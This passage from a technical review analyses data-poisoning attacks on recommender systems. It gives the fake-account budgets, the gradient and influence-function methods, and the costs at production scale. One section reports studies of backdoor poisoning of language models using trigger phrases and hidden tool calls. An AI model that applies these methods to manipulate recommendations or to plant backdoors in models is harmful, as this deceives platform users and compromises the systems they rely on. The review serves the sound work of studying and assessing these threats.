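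Mao and colleagues compared IndirectAD with Tang and colleagues' attack, which promotes the target directly. The table shows the share of the chosen audience whose top 20 contained the target when the victim model was also WRMF.

| Dataset | Budget | Fake users | No attack | Direct attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 0.1% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon books | 0.05% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
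| Amazon arts and crafts | 0.1% | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 0.05% | 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Steam games | 0.1% | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| Steam games | 0.05% | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.1% | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.05% | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

Each budget is a share of the users the attacker trained the surrogate on, who were half of all users, so the fake users are an even smaller share of the whole dataset. The attack also worked on the two autoencoders, which both had a hit rate of 0.76% on the book data at the larger budget.

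These percentages represent very few people. Every hit rate on the book data is a multiple of 0.0952%, or one user in 1,050. If the audience had about 1,050 users, the best result was 12 people reached with ten fake accounts. The MovieLens result with a single fake user is even weaker, because the 0.38-percentage-point increase in hit rate is smaller than the 0.47-point difference between the two measurements without any attack.

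The audience on the book data was a group of readers with similar histories. When Mao and colleagues chose the audience at random instead, the hit rate fell from 1.14% to 0.40% with the larger budget and from 0.38% to 0.01% with the smaller one. They attribute the drop to the fact that one trigger that suits a mixed group is hard to find.

IndirectAD's advantage over the direct attack also varied between tests. In a later comparison, again on the book data with a random audience, the direct attack reached 0.31% at the larger budget, rather than the earlier zero, and IndirectAD reached 0.74%. At the smaller budget they were nearly equal, at 0.15% and 0.19%. Linking the target to a trigger seems to help, since even a trigger chosen by a simpler popularity rule gave 0.53% with the original audience, but how much it helps with only five accounts is uncertain.

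None of the four datasets had more than 32,000 users. If an attack's success depends on the share of fake users, 0.05% of a platform with 100 million users is still 50,000 accounts. Mao and colleagues do not claim that their results would apply to large commercial platforms, where an attacker would also have to pay for the accounts and evade fraud detection.

### A single fake account

Huang and Li (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, reduced the number of fake users to one, with up to 50 items. Their attacker knows all the real ratings but not the type of recommender. The attacker gathers items that share at least one user with the target, adds some popular items as cover, and trains a neural network to choose the most influential combination.

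Huang and Li compared an attack that uses one fake user with attacks that use 50. On most of the datasets and recommenders they tested, the one-user attack achieved at least half the hit rate of the best 50-user attack. The table shows a few of the results, measured over the top 50 items.

| Dataset | Real users | Recommender | One fake user | Best attack with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car products | 2,928 | Item-based | 20.4% | 32.4% |
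| Home improvement | 1,208 | Item-based | 19.4% | 29.5% |
| Home improvement | 1,208 | WMF, a matrix factorisation | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Last.fm | 1,892 | Item-based | 11.7% | 22.7% |

Huang and Li do not report the hit rates before the attack, so some of this exposure may have existed already. The item-based result on home-improvement products is probably a real effect, because two older attacks that also used one fake user scored zero there.

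These datasets are small enough for one user to matter. The average home-improvement product had 3.3 interactions, so one fake interaction was a large addition. In the car-products dataset, a top-50 list covers 2.7% of the catalogue, so a product can enter it much more easily than a top ten. Real users in that dataset had seven interactions on average, so a fake profile with 50 would look unusual.

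One account was between 0.03% and 0.08% of the users in these datasets. If the required number of accounts grows in proportion to the number of users, an equivalent attack on a platform with 100 million users would take between 34,000 and 83,000 accounts. A few accounts might be enough for an item with little competition if the number depends only on local counts, as in the tent example. Huang and Li's results are consistent with both possibilities.

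### Language models and a near-constant number

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this question directly on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

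Later work shows that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour being trained. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that trained an existing model to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, taught models to run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text and counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With one type of trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters, but on only 13.1% for one with 600 million. A different trigger succeeded on only 10.5% for the larger model. All the models trained on the same amount of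 text, so the results show the effect of model size, not dataset size.

The number of fake users needed to attack a recommender may not stay nearly constant as the dataset grows, because real data can counteract this attack more than it counteracts an attack on a language model. Souly and colleagues used a trigger phrase meant to be absent from normal text, so adding more normal text gave the model few or no examples of the phrase with a normal continuation. An item in a recommendation list always competes with other items, and more real users may add support for those items. Souly and colleagues also note that larger language models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the additional clean text, but a recommender does not necessarily become more sensitive to individual examples as its platform grows.

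The closest equivalent in a recommender is to promote a target only after a trigger item. Suppose k fake histories contain the trigger followed by the target, and m real histories contain the trigger followed by something else. The target then follows the trigger in this share of cases:

k / (k + m)

If 250 fake and 1,000 real histories contain the trigger, 20% of them are fake. If the platform grows tenfold and the trigger's audience grows with it, the same 250 fake histories make up 2.4%. A trigger that almost nobody uses would keep the fake share high at any platform size, but few people would see the result. An attacker targeting a language model avoids this trade-off by typing the trigger phrase into the prompt or planting it where the model will read it.

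A recommender study could copy Souly and colleagues' design by adding the same 60 fake users to 6,000, 60,000 and 600,000 real ones. No such test from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist. The closest earlier study is *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models* (2020), in which Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues drew many samples from three datasets and ran six rule-based attacks on three recommenders. Attacks were less effective when the table of users and items was larger or denser, but more effective when there were more users per item. They suggest that a target then has fewer rival items to overtake. Adding users to a fixed catalogue increases both the table's size and the number of users per item, so the two findings imply opposite effects as a platform gains users.

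### Popular and unpopular targets

The number of fake users needed also depends on the target item's popularity, but published findings conflict on its effect. Tang and colleagues found their attack less effective for less popular targets. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) reports that older profile pollution attacks on the least popular fifth of items could fail or even make the target less visible. But Huang and colleagues' 2021 attack multiplied the small audience of unpopular items many times over.

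The conflict comes partly from the choice of measure. Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD on book data for targets at four levels of popularity. The results below are for one of the autoencoders, with a budget of 0.1%.

| Target's popularity | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | Gain in points | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.265% | 0.433% | 0.168 | 1.6 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 0.027% | 0.496% | 0.468 | 18 |
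| 50th to 75th percentile | 0.008% | 0.082% | 0.074 | 10.5 |
| Bottom half | 0.020% | 0.074% | 0.055 | 3.8 |

Promoting the most popular books produced a larger gain in percentage points than promoting those in the bottom half, but a smaller multiple. Fairly popular books did best on both measures, perhaps because they were close enough to readers' tastes but not already in many lists.

The recommender's formula matters too. Suppose the shop with the tent divides each count by the popularity of both products:

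similarity = shared viewers ÷ √(tent's viewers × other product's viewers)

The tent has 10,000 viewers. The tenth item has 1,600, of whom 40 also viewed the tent, which gives a similarity of 0.01. If 3 of a lantern's viewers also viewed the tent, overtaking the tenth item takes two fake users when the lantern has 20 viewers and 48 when it has 2,500. With plain counts of shared viewers, it would take 38 in both cases. Dividing by popularity stops bestsellers from filling every list, but it makes obscure items easier to promote unless the shop also requires a minimum number of shared viewers.

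The way a model is trained can also affect how vulnerable it is to fake users. Wang, Yin and colleagues explain that ordinary training pulls users and popular items together and pushes unpopular items away, so an unpopular target starts far from most users. Contrastive learning, an additional training objective, spreads users and items more evenly and brings unpopular items closer to users. Wang, Yin and colleagues used randomly built fake profiles to attack a standard recommender and four versions with contrastive learning on two datasets. These versions kept their overall accuracy under attack, but all four recommended the target items to more users than the standard model did.

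## The cost of training a model to plan an attack

Testing each set of fake users on a surrogate model requires a training run. At one hour per run, 1,000 tests take about six weeks. An attacker with more hardware can run many tests at once, so the limit is mainly money.

An attacker cannot make the operator retrain more often by spending more money. If the operator retrains once a week, the attacker has about four chances a month to correct a failing plan, however little the surrogate costs.

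### The size of production models

Academic surrogates typically have a few million parameters and learn from a table of clicks, while production recommenders are much larger. Kuaishou trained its generative recommender OneRec on 90 servers with eight GPUs each, according to the *OneRec Technical Report*. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that needs far less computation. ByteDance, which runs the Chinese video app Douyin, replaced a ranking model of 16 million parameters with the much larger one in *RankMixer* (2025). *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) enlarged that design again, and the table gives its figures for advertising.

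| Source | Operator | Parameters | Training data | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou | 0.9 billion | 18 billion samples a day | 720 GPUs |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Kuaishou | 1 billion in service, 8 billion in tests | Five days of streamed data in tests | 90% less than OneRec |
| *RankMixer* | ByteDance | 1.1 billion in service | Trillions of records a day, for two weeks | Hundreds of GPUs |
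| Jiang and colleagues | ByteDance | 7 billion in service, 15 billion in tests | 300 million sampled records a day | 256 GPUs |

ByteDance's counts leave out the embedding tables, which store a list of numbers for every user, item and other category. These tables can be far larger than the rest of the model. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a system at Kuaishou with 100 trillion parameters, which take up more than 200 terabytes. *Kunlun* (2026) describes an advertising model at Meta trained on more than 70 billion examples, each used once.

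Training a full-size surrogate once would cost roughly $190,000, based on OneRec's figures and an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. OneRec converged after about 100 billion samples, or five and a half days of data. If all 720 GPUs spent five and a half days on one run, it took 96,000 GPU-hours. An attacker who needed 50 runs to refine the fake data would pay almost $10 million, or about $1 million with OneRec-V2's savings. A defender who retrains to test the effect of removing suspicious accounts would pay the same per run.

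A cruder surrogate might be good enough, since OneRec improved fastest over its first 10 billion samples, a tenth of the total. But those samples amount to more than half a day of Kuaishou's internal data, which no outsider has. Larger models also need longer histories. Jiang and colleagues found that 14 days of data were enough when they enlarged a live-streaming model from 30 million to 90 million parameters, but growing from 500 million to about 2 billion required 60 days of data, or about a trillion records at 17 billion sampled records a day.

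A company's largest recommendation model may never serve users directly. In *Rec-Distill*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained "teacher" models with up to 24 billion parameters at ByteDance. Smaller "student" models learn from the recorded interactions and the teacher's predictions, and only the students serve users. Fake interactions could therefore affect a student both directly and through a teacher trained on them. One teacher can train several students, including models at different stages of the recommendation chain, and an attacker's single surrogate model represents none of this teacher-student structure.

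### How soon new data take effect

The retraining interval includes the wait before training uses an interaction, the training itself, and the time to copy new parameters to the machines that serve users. Streaming updates shorten the first two. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song et al., 2026) describes both streaming and batch training at Meta. Production models that depend on fresh data learn from a live stream and use each example within seconds. Meta also saves the stream every hour to tables, which its engineers use for experiments and to prepare new models, sometimes days later. A fake interaction could therefore enter the current model almost at once and its replacement the following week.

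Kuaishou also trains continuously. OneRec goes through a long initial training and then keeps learning from real-time data. *TAGR* (2026) describes a model for live-stream advertising that trains on small batches as they arrive and periodically copies its parameters to the serving machines. The serving software in *RecoGEM* (2026) handles online updates for more than ten families of generative recommenders, including OneRec-V2, and had been running for over nine months by November 2026. At ByteDance, Ding and colleagues say even the teacher must train on streaming data, because its predictions quickly get worse once it stops.

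Copying the parameters can take longer than learning them. Yu and colleagues found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. They calculate that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit network takes over 26 minutes, and sending all of it takes more than four hours. A recommender that learns within seconds may therefore make recommendations using parameters half an hour old. Stale models lose accuracy, so operators want to shorten this delay. Yu and colleagues' system, LiveUpdate, trains small corrections on the serving machines, which brought the delay below one second in tests on production-scale data.

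Many other services still retrain periodically. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of machine learning in general, cites industrial pipelines that take hours to days to run, on schedules that operators fixed for predictability. It also found that when the pipeline is slow, fixed schedules are more robust than retraining in response to detected changes.

A service that copies new parameters every half hour gives an attacker up to 48 chances a day to adjust a plan, compared with four a month under weekly retraining. But the results are harder to interpret, because real users also change the model during that time. The attacker also may not know which interactions the model learns from. In its online stage, OneRec drops the half of viewing sessions with the shortest viewing times. OneRec-V2 adds a stage that rewards a recommendation only if the viewing time ranks in the top quarter, after adjusting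 for the user's habits and the video's length. A surrogate trained on a plain table of clicks leaves out both rules.

### Poisoning as one problem inside another

The attacker's problem of choosing fake data D′ contains a second problem, training the surrogate on the real and fake data together. To measure how well a choice works, Tang and colleagues use a loss, A, which falls as the target rises in real users' rankings:

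A = − sum over real users u of log( exp(r(u, t)) ÷ sum over all items i of exp(r(u, i)) )

where r(u, i) is the surrogate's score for user u and item i, and t is the target. The fraction approaches 1 when the user's score for the target is far above all other scores. The attacker uses A instead of the hit rate because the hit rate jumps when an item enters a list and stays flat otherwise. A changes smoothly, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to each fake interaction would affect it. These values together form the gradient.

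The attacker needs the gradient because there are too many possible sets of fake data to try them all. Tang and colleagues built a toy dataset with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. The fake users and items form 30,000 pairs, each of which can be a click or not, so there are 2^30,000 possible sets of fake data.

The method starts with fake data and trains the surrogate for L steps. It then computes the gradient, shifts every fake cell a little in the direction that lowers A, and turns each cell back into a click or a blank. In the toy test, a cell became a click if its value was at least 0.2. The method repeats this cycle T times. With L = 100 and T = 50, the surrogate trains for 5,000 steps in total, which takes little time on 900 users.

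### Following the gradient through training

Fake data can affect A in two ways, and the exact gradient has a term for each:

dA/dD′ = ∂A/∂D′ + ∂A/∂θ_L × dθ_L/dD′

The partial derivative ∂A/∂D′ is the direct effect of the fake data when the parameters stay fixed. The other term is the effect through training, where θ_L stands for the parameters after the last step. To calculate it, the attacker has to go through the training steps one by one. Ordinary gradient descent updates the parameters by

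θ_l = θ_(l−1) − α × g(θ_(l−1), D′)

where g is the gradient of the training error and α is the step size. The fake data influence this step directly through g, and also through θ_(l−1), which earlier steps have already shaped. Differentiating both sides gives

dθ_l/dD′ = (I − αH_(l−1)) × dθ_(l−1)/dD′ − αG_(l−1)

H describes how g changes with the parameters, G describes how g changes with the fake data, and I is the identity matrix. The starting parameters do not depend on the fake data, so the derivative begins at zero. Applying the rule L times gives

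dθ_L/dD′ = −α × sum over l = 1 to L of (I − αH_(L−1)) × … × (I − αH_l) × G_(l−1)

Each term in the sum is the influence of the fake data at one step, carried forward through all the steps after it.

A computer evaluates this backwards. It starts with ∂A/∂θ_L, a list of m numbers for a model with m parameters, and multiplies it by one bracket at a time, without writing out the large matrices. H and G at each step depend on the parameters at that step, so the attacker has to store all m parameters for each of the L steps, which takes O(Lm) memory. Each backward step takes time proportional to m, so the extra time is also O(Lm) for one change to the fake data. Making T changes multiplies the time by T, but the attacker can reuse the memory.

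Storing the parameters at every training step is feasible for a small surrogate. Tang and colleagues' matrix factorisation model for a real dataset had about 3.5 million parameters, which take up 14 megabytes at four bytes each, so storing them for 100 steps takes 1.4 gigabytes. A model with a billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes at two bytes each, and storing it for an assumed 100,000 steps would take 200 terabytes.

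### Unrolling only the last steps

Researchers call this step-by-step calculation "unrolling" the training. The simplest way to reduce the memory and extra time it needs is to unroll only the last τ steps, which brings both down to O(τm). The attacker still trains the surrogate for all L steps but ignores how the fake data influenced the early ones.

A model with a single parameter q makes the error visible. Suppose training moves q towards a value x that the fake data can change, covering a fraction c of the remaining distance at each step:

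q_l = q_(l−1) + c × (x − q_(l−1))

After L steps, the derivative of q with respect to x is 1 − (1 − c)^L. Unrolling only the last τ steps gives 1 − (1 − c)^τ.

| Fraction c | All 100 steps | Last 20 steps | Last 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The last five steps recover 41% of the true gradient when q learns quickly, but only about 8% when it learns slowly. With one parameter, the attacker could compensate by making larger changes to the fake data. But in a real model some parameters learn faster than others, so using only the last five steps shrinks parts of the gradient by different amounts and changes its direction.

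On the toy dataset, Tang and colleagues measured how often the target appeared in real users' top ten recommendations. Unrolling all 100 steps gave a hit rate of 0.568, or about 511 of the 900 users. Unrolling about 5% of the steps gave 0.368, or about 331 users. Partial unrolling kept 65% of the hit rate while using a twentieth of the memory. Overall recommendation accuracy barely changed, so an operator who monitored only that would not have noticed the attack.

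These conditions strongly favoured the attacker. There was one fake user for every nine real ones, the victim was the same kind of model as the surrogate, and a top-ten list covered 3% of the catalogue. Tang and colleagues warn that the 65% figure may not hold for other datasets or surrogates.

### Holding the trained parameters fixed

Attackers can avoid unrolling by keeping only the partial derivative ∂A/∂D′, but for many recommenders this derivative is zero. For example, a matrix factorisation trained by gradient descent predicts a score from the user vector p_u and the item vector q_i alone, so changing a fake click while these vectors stay fixed changes no prediction.

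The shortcut works only with surrogates whose predictions use the click data directly. One is WRMF, the weighted matrix factorisation described earlier, when the attacker trains it by alternating least squares. This method holds the items' numbers fixed while it solves for the users', then does the reverse. After training, the scores for item i satisfy

r_i = U (UᵀU + λI)⁻¹ Uᵀ x_i

where U contains the numbers of all real and fake users, x_i is the item's column of clicks, and λ is a constant that keeps the numbers small. If U stays fixed, the formula gives the effect of each fake click on every real user's score for that item. In reality U does not stay fixed. A new click changes the fake user's own numbers when the model retrains, and through the items it changes everyone else's.

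Tang and colleagues designed another surrogate for this purpose, an item-based autoencoder called ItemAE. It takes an item's column of clicks, compresses it and rebuilds it as a column of scores. The fake clicks are part of the input, so the partial derivative is not zero, and standard machine-learning software can compute it.

On the toy data, the attack with ItemAE worked using the partial derivative alone. Adding many unrolled steps made it much stronger, although unrolling all 100 did not give the best result. Tang and colleagues suggest that a slightly wrong gradient can help the search escape a mediocre solution, much as random noise helps when training neural networks.

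Tang and colleagues criticise four earlier attacks for ignoring the effect through training. They include *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) by Fang, Gong and Liu, which they classify, despite its title, with the attacks that rely on the partial derivative. They argue that researchers who test only weak attacks will underestimate the threat. They did not run Fang, Gong and Liu's complete attack, but they tested the same kind of gradient on real data, with the results described below.

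### Estimating the effect of retraining

An influence function estimates where retraining would move the parameters without retraining or storing any steps. It assumes that training has reached a minimum θ̂, where the average gradient over all N training examples is zero. If the attacker adds an example z with a small weight ε, the minimum moves until the gradients balance again:

average gradient + ε × ∇ℓ(z) = 0

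where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the error on z. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

H is the same matrix as before, now averaged over the training examples. Adding one ordinary example corresponds to ε = 1/N. The attacker estimates the change in a user's score for the target by multiplying this shift in the parameters by the gradient of the score.

For a model with 3.5 million parameters, H has about 12 trillion entries. In practice, the attacker never builds H and instead approximates H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) from products of H with individual vectors, which take much less computation.

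The estimate is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a recommender scores an item by its mean rating, every real user has rated it 0, and three fake users each rate it 1.

| Real ratings | True score after retraining | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.00596 | 0.00600 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.600 |

The error depends on the share of fake ratings among the target item's ratings, not on the size of the whole dataset. An attack on an obscure item can therefore be far too large for the approximation even if fake users are a tiny share of the platform. Adding up separate estimates also misses how fake examples strengthen or weaken each other, and neural network training often stops before it reaches an exact minimum.

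In *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) estimate that retraining an online recommender takes a few hours to days, and they built their attack, LOKI, around this estimate. Their attacker has every user's full history but receives little feedback and does not know the victim model's architecture or when the operator retrains it. If an attack appears to have no effect, the attacker cannot tell whether it has failed or the model has not yet been retrained.

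LOKI combines the rankings of several surrogates by voting. It divides the catalogue into groups of similar items, with separate groups for the targets and for items that the targeted users have already chosen. A reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and error, builds each fake history by choosing one group after another, and LOKI then draws a specific item from each. LOKI calculates the reward for each attempt from the influence function instead of retraining the surrogates. Choosing groups rather than single items also leaves the program far fewer options to learn about.

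Zhang, Li and colleagues tested LOKI on Amazon beauty product data with 22,363 users and 12,101 items. They chose 20 target items and 20 target users, then added about 670 fake users, equal to 3% of the real ones, with 15 interactions each. Real users averaged only 6.5 interactions, so the fake users increased the total number of interactions by about 7%.

LOKI reached a display rate of 0.055 against FPMC, a model that combines matrix factorisation with the order of purchases. The display rate is the share of the chosen users whose top ten recommendations include a target, averaged here over the targets, so a typical target reached about one of the 20 users. On average, LOKI's display rate was more than eight times that of the best rule-based attack tested.

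The result is less general than the abstract suggests. The abstract mentions two datasets and four models, but the experiments cover only one dataset and two models. It is also unclear how different the surrogates were from the victim. Zhang, Li and colleagues call the test "leave-one-out", which implies that they left the victim's own type out of the surrogates, but they also describe combining all the methods. They do not compare the influence estimates with the results of real retraining, so the estimation error in their attack is unknown.

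Some newer attacks, such as IndirectAD from 2025, avoid full retraining only while choosing a trigger item.

### Transfer between models

Tang and colleagues tested transfer on data from Gowalla, a service where people recorded the places they visited. Removing users and places with few visits left about 13,100 users and 14,000 places. They added 131 fake users, or 1%, and trained each victim model from scratch on the combined data. Each attack promoted five places together, and a hit meant that at least one of them appeared in a user's top 50 recommendations.

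The victims were the two surrogate types and four other recommenders. NCF passes user and item IDs through a neural network, and Mult-VAE is an autoencoder that reconstructs a user's history. CML maps users and items into a shared space and recommends the nearest items, while ItemCF is an item-based neighbourhood method. The table gives results for an attack planned on WRMF, with the last 10% of training steps unrolled. "Popular" means the top 5% of places and "unpopular" the bottom half.

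| Victim | Popular, before | Popular, after | Unpopular, before | Unpopular, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 10.14% | 14.05% | 0.05% | 1.83% |
| ItemAE | 10.43% | 12.68% | 0.05% | 1.39% |
| NCF | 11.77% | 12.54% | 0.18% | 1.75% |
| Mult-VAE | 9.57% | 16.82% | 0.25% | 1.14% |
| CML | 11.59% | 15.95% | 0.19% | 1.74% |
| ItemCF | 14.98% | 25.54% | 0.69% | 1.94% |

The attack raised the hit rate for every victim. For popular targets, the gain was almost 11 percentage points for ItemCF, about 7 for Mult-VAE, 4 for WRMF and less than 1 for NCF. Tang and colleagues had planned the attack using WRMF as the surrogate, so how easily fake data can influence a victim seems to matter at least as much as how closely the victim resembles the surrogate. NCF is also an exception to their general finding that popular targets are easier to promote, since its gain was larger for unpopular ones.

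The choice of surrogate still affects how well an attack works on a given victim. The most damaging attacks on WRMF and ItemAE were those planned on the same type of model. An attack planned on ItemAE with only the partial derivative worked particularly well against Mult-VAE, perhaps because both are autoencoders. ItemCF, which doesn't learn numbers for users or items, was much more resistant to every attack except the one in the table. CML measures distances where WRMF multiplies numbers, but this made little difference. Tang and colleagues infer that the fake users pull the targets closer to real users by either measure.

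Better gradients did not always make attacks transfer better. With WRMF as the surrogate, the unrolled attack usually did much better than one based on the partial derivative, the kind of gradient Tang and colleagues attribute to Fang, Gong and Liu. But the two versions also trained WRMF by different methods, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference. With ItemAE, unrolling 10% of the steps did not improve the attack against most victims. The extra computation may fit the fake data more closely to quirks of the surrogate that the victim does not share.

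A mismatch between models can also expose the attack. The fake users planned using WRMF clicked on popular and unpopular places in nearly the same proportions as real users. They did not stand out among the user representations that WRMF learned, but they formed a suspicious cluster among those that Mult-VAE learned.

All the victims in these tests learned from a fixed table of clicks, whereas ByteDance's ranking models use more than 300 or even 500 features of users, items and their histories. The victims also did not keep learning afterwards, as a streaming recommender does. A streaming recommender starts from parameters it has already learned and takes only a few steps on each new batch, so a trained surrogate with a few unrolled steps could be a realistic imitation of it rather than a crude shortcut.

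But the effect might fade once the fake users stop. In the one-parameter example with c = 0.01, if later real data move q back towards its old value, 37% of the change remains after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000. An obscure item might keep its advantage longer. As Yu and colleagues explain, training changes an embedding only when its user or item occurs in the current batch, so an item with few real interactions gets few corrections.

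## Planning an attack from the recommender's own responses

An attacker who knows neither the recommender's model nor its data can still see its recommendations. In several attacks, the attacker makes up for the missing knowledge by trying something, looking at the resulting recommendations and adjusting the plan.

An attacker can collect two kinds of feedback. The first is the current model's recommendations. The attacker supplies a history, for example by clicking two items from a new account, and reads the top-K list. This takes one query, and the answer arrives immediately. The second is the effect of injected data. The attacker adds fake users, waits for the operator to train on them, and checks whether the target appears in more lists. This takes a whole retraining interval and uses part of the injection budget as well as queries.

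An attacker might send a hundred queries to the current model in an afternoon, but getting a hundred rounds of feedback on injected data takes almost two years if the operator retrains weekly, or about two days if it deploys new parameters every half hour. Fake users also stay in the data, so each trial starts with data that earlier trials have already changed.

### Estimating a gradient by trial and error

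Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on an oblivious recommender*, studied an operator who trains without considering that some users may be fake. Their attacker cannot calculate the gradient needed to improve the fake ratings, so they estimate it from trials. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Recommendation* (2018), gives the details.

The attack starts with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces fake profiles and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Once the fakes look realistic, the attacker takes 64 of them and adjusts their ratings. Let Z be the table of fake ratings and f(Z) the attacker's loss after the recommender has trained on the real ratings and Z together. If the aim is to hide a rival's film from one user, f(Z) is that user's predicted rating of the film. The attacker shifts Z slightly in K directions, refits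 the recommender each time, and combines the results:

estimated gradient = (1/α) × sum over h = 1 to K of (f(Z + αZ_h) − f(Z)) × Z_h

Here α is the size of the shift, and each direction Z_h is one of the main patterns in the current fake ratings. Each step requires K + 1 fits, so with K = 5 and up to 21 steps, an attack took up to 126 fits. Attacks on whole groups of films ran for 30 steps, or 180 fits.

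On a MovieLens dataset with 943 real users, Christakopoulou and Banerjee removed the top film from a chosen user's top ten in 53 of 55 attempts. It was much harder to lower a film's average predicted rating among everyone who had not rated it. The average fell by the intended one point for only 6 of 29 films, and for another 6 it did not fall at all, because the fake users lowered some people's predictions and raised others'.

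Targeting the one user with the highest prediction worked better. For *The Joy Luck Club*, this lowered the predictions of the five most interested users by 8 points on average. The scale ends at 5, so a fall that large means the predictions were far outside it. The attacked model was probably badly fitted, and a better model's predictions might have changed less.

All of this feedback came from a system the attacker controlled. The attacker knew the type of model, its loss function and all the ratings, and refitted the model privately. In effect, this model was a surrogate with the same design and data as the victim. If the attacker had to wait for an operator who retrains weekly to do the 126 fits, one attack would take almost two and a half years.

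### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning replaces the estimated gradient with a program, called an agent, that learns which choices work well. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies reinforcement learning to attacks on black-box recommenders. Its agent builds fake histories one item at a time, injects them and uses the reward to improve the next ones. Choosing directly from a large catalogue would make learning slow, so *PoisonRec* arranges the items as the leaves of a tree. The agent reaches an item through a series of choices between branches, and 16 two-way choices are enough to reach any of 65,536 items.

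*PoisonRec* uses the target items' page views as its reward, according to *Adversarial Attacks for Black-box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). A seller may be able to read this number in the shop's own statistics, without any spying accounts. However, page views also depend on prices, advertising and the season. If the recommender has to retrain, the attacker also has to wait one retraining interval for each reward.

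CopyAttack, from Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*, copies real people's histories from another service instead of inventing fake ones. In one test, the agent copied profiles from the film site Flixster into a MovieLens dataset with 19,267 users. The state consists of the target item and the profiles already injected. An action has two parts:

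- The agent chooses a profile by moving down a tree of similar users, which leaves out everyone whose history lacks the target.
- It then decides how much of that profile to keep, from 10% to 100%, centred on the target.

The reward was the target's hit rate among 50 accounts that the attacker set up beforehand. The agent could inject up to 30 profiles and checked the accounts after every three injections, so one attempt gave it at most ten rewards, based on 500 recommendation lists in total.

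The victim recommender, PinSage, was not retrained between these checks. PinSage is a graph neural network that computes a vector for each user and item from its neighbours in the graph of interactions. Injecting a profile added neighbours, which changed the recommendations immediately even though the model's parameters stayed fixed. CopyAttack could therefore get its reward without waiting for retraining, which is possible with only some types of recommender.

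The attack raised the hit rate in the top 20 from 3.8% to 26.0%. The researchers ranked each test item against only 100 random items, because ranking the full catalogue took too long. If they did the same for the targets, a random ordering would have put a target in the top 20 about 20% of the time. The attack would then have lifted obscure films from well below chance to slightly above it, which is a much weaker result than reaching the top 20 of a full catalogue.

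Counting only the 30 copied profiles also understates the budget. They contained 695 films on average, compared with 23 for real users, so they made up 0.16% of the users but added almost 5% to the interactions. Every copied profile also included the target, which had fewer than ten real interactions.

### Whether a real attacker could obtain the reward

In their later paper, Fan and colleagues consider it infeasible for an outsider to collect rewards from a recommender that has to retrain, because the attacker would need to know when it updates. They recommend this kind of attack mainly to companies that want to test their own systems. They ran such a test against NeuMF, a neural recommender. Each attempt used 30 profiles with a check after every three, so it required ten rounds of retraining.

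Even an attacker who knew the schedule would get a noisy signal. With 50 accounts, the attacker can measure the hit rate only in steps of two percentage points. Suppose an attack gets the target shown to 1% of users, roughly what the optimised attacks described earlier achieved on MovieLens and Amazon books. If the attacker's accounts are typical users, the chance that none of the 50 sees the target is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so in most checks the agent would wrongly conclude that the attack had failed. With 500 accounts the chance falls below 1%, but the attacker then has to run 500 accounts with believable histories just to measure the result.

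An attacker can also undo an attempt in a simulation, but not on a live platform. An agent that learns by repeating the same attack must start each attempt with a recommender unaffected by the earlier ones. An outsider could delete the fake accounts, but a recommender that keeps learning from its existing parameters would still retain some of their influence.

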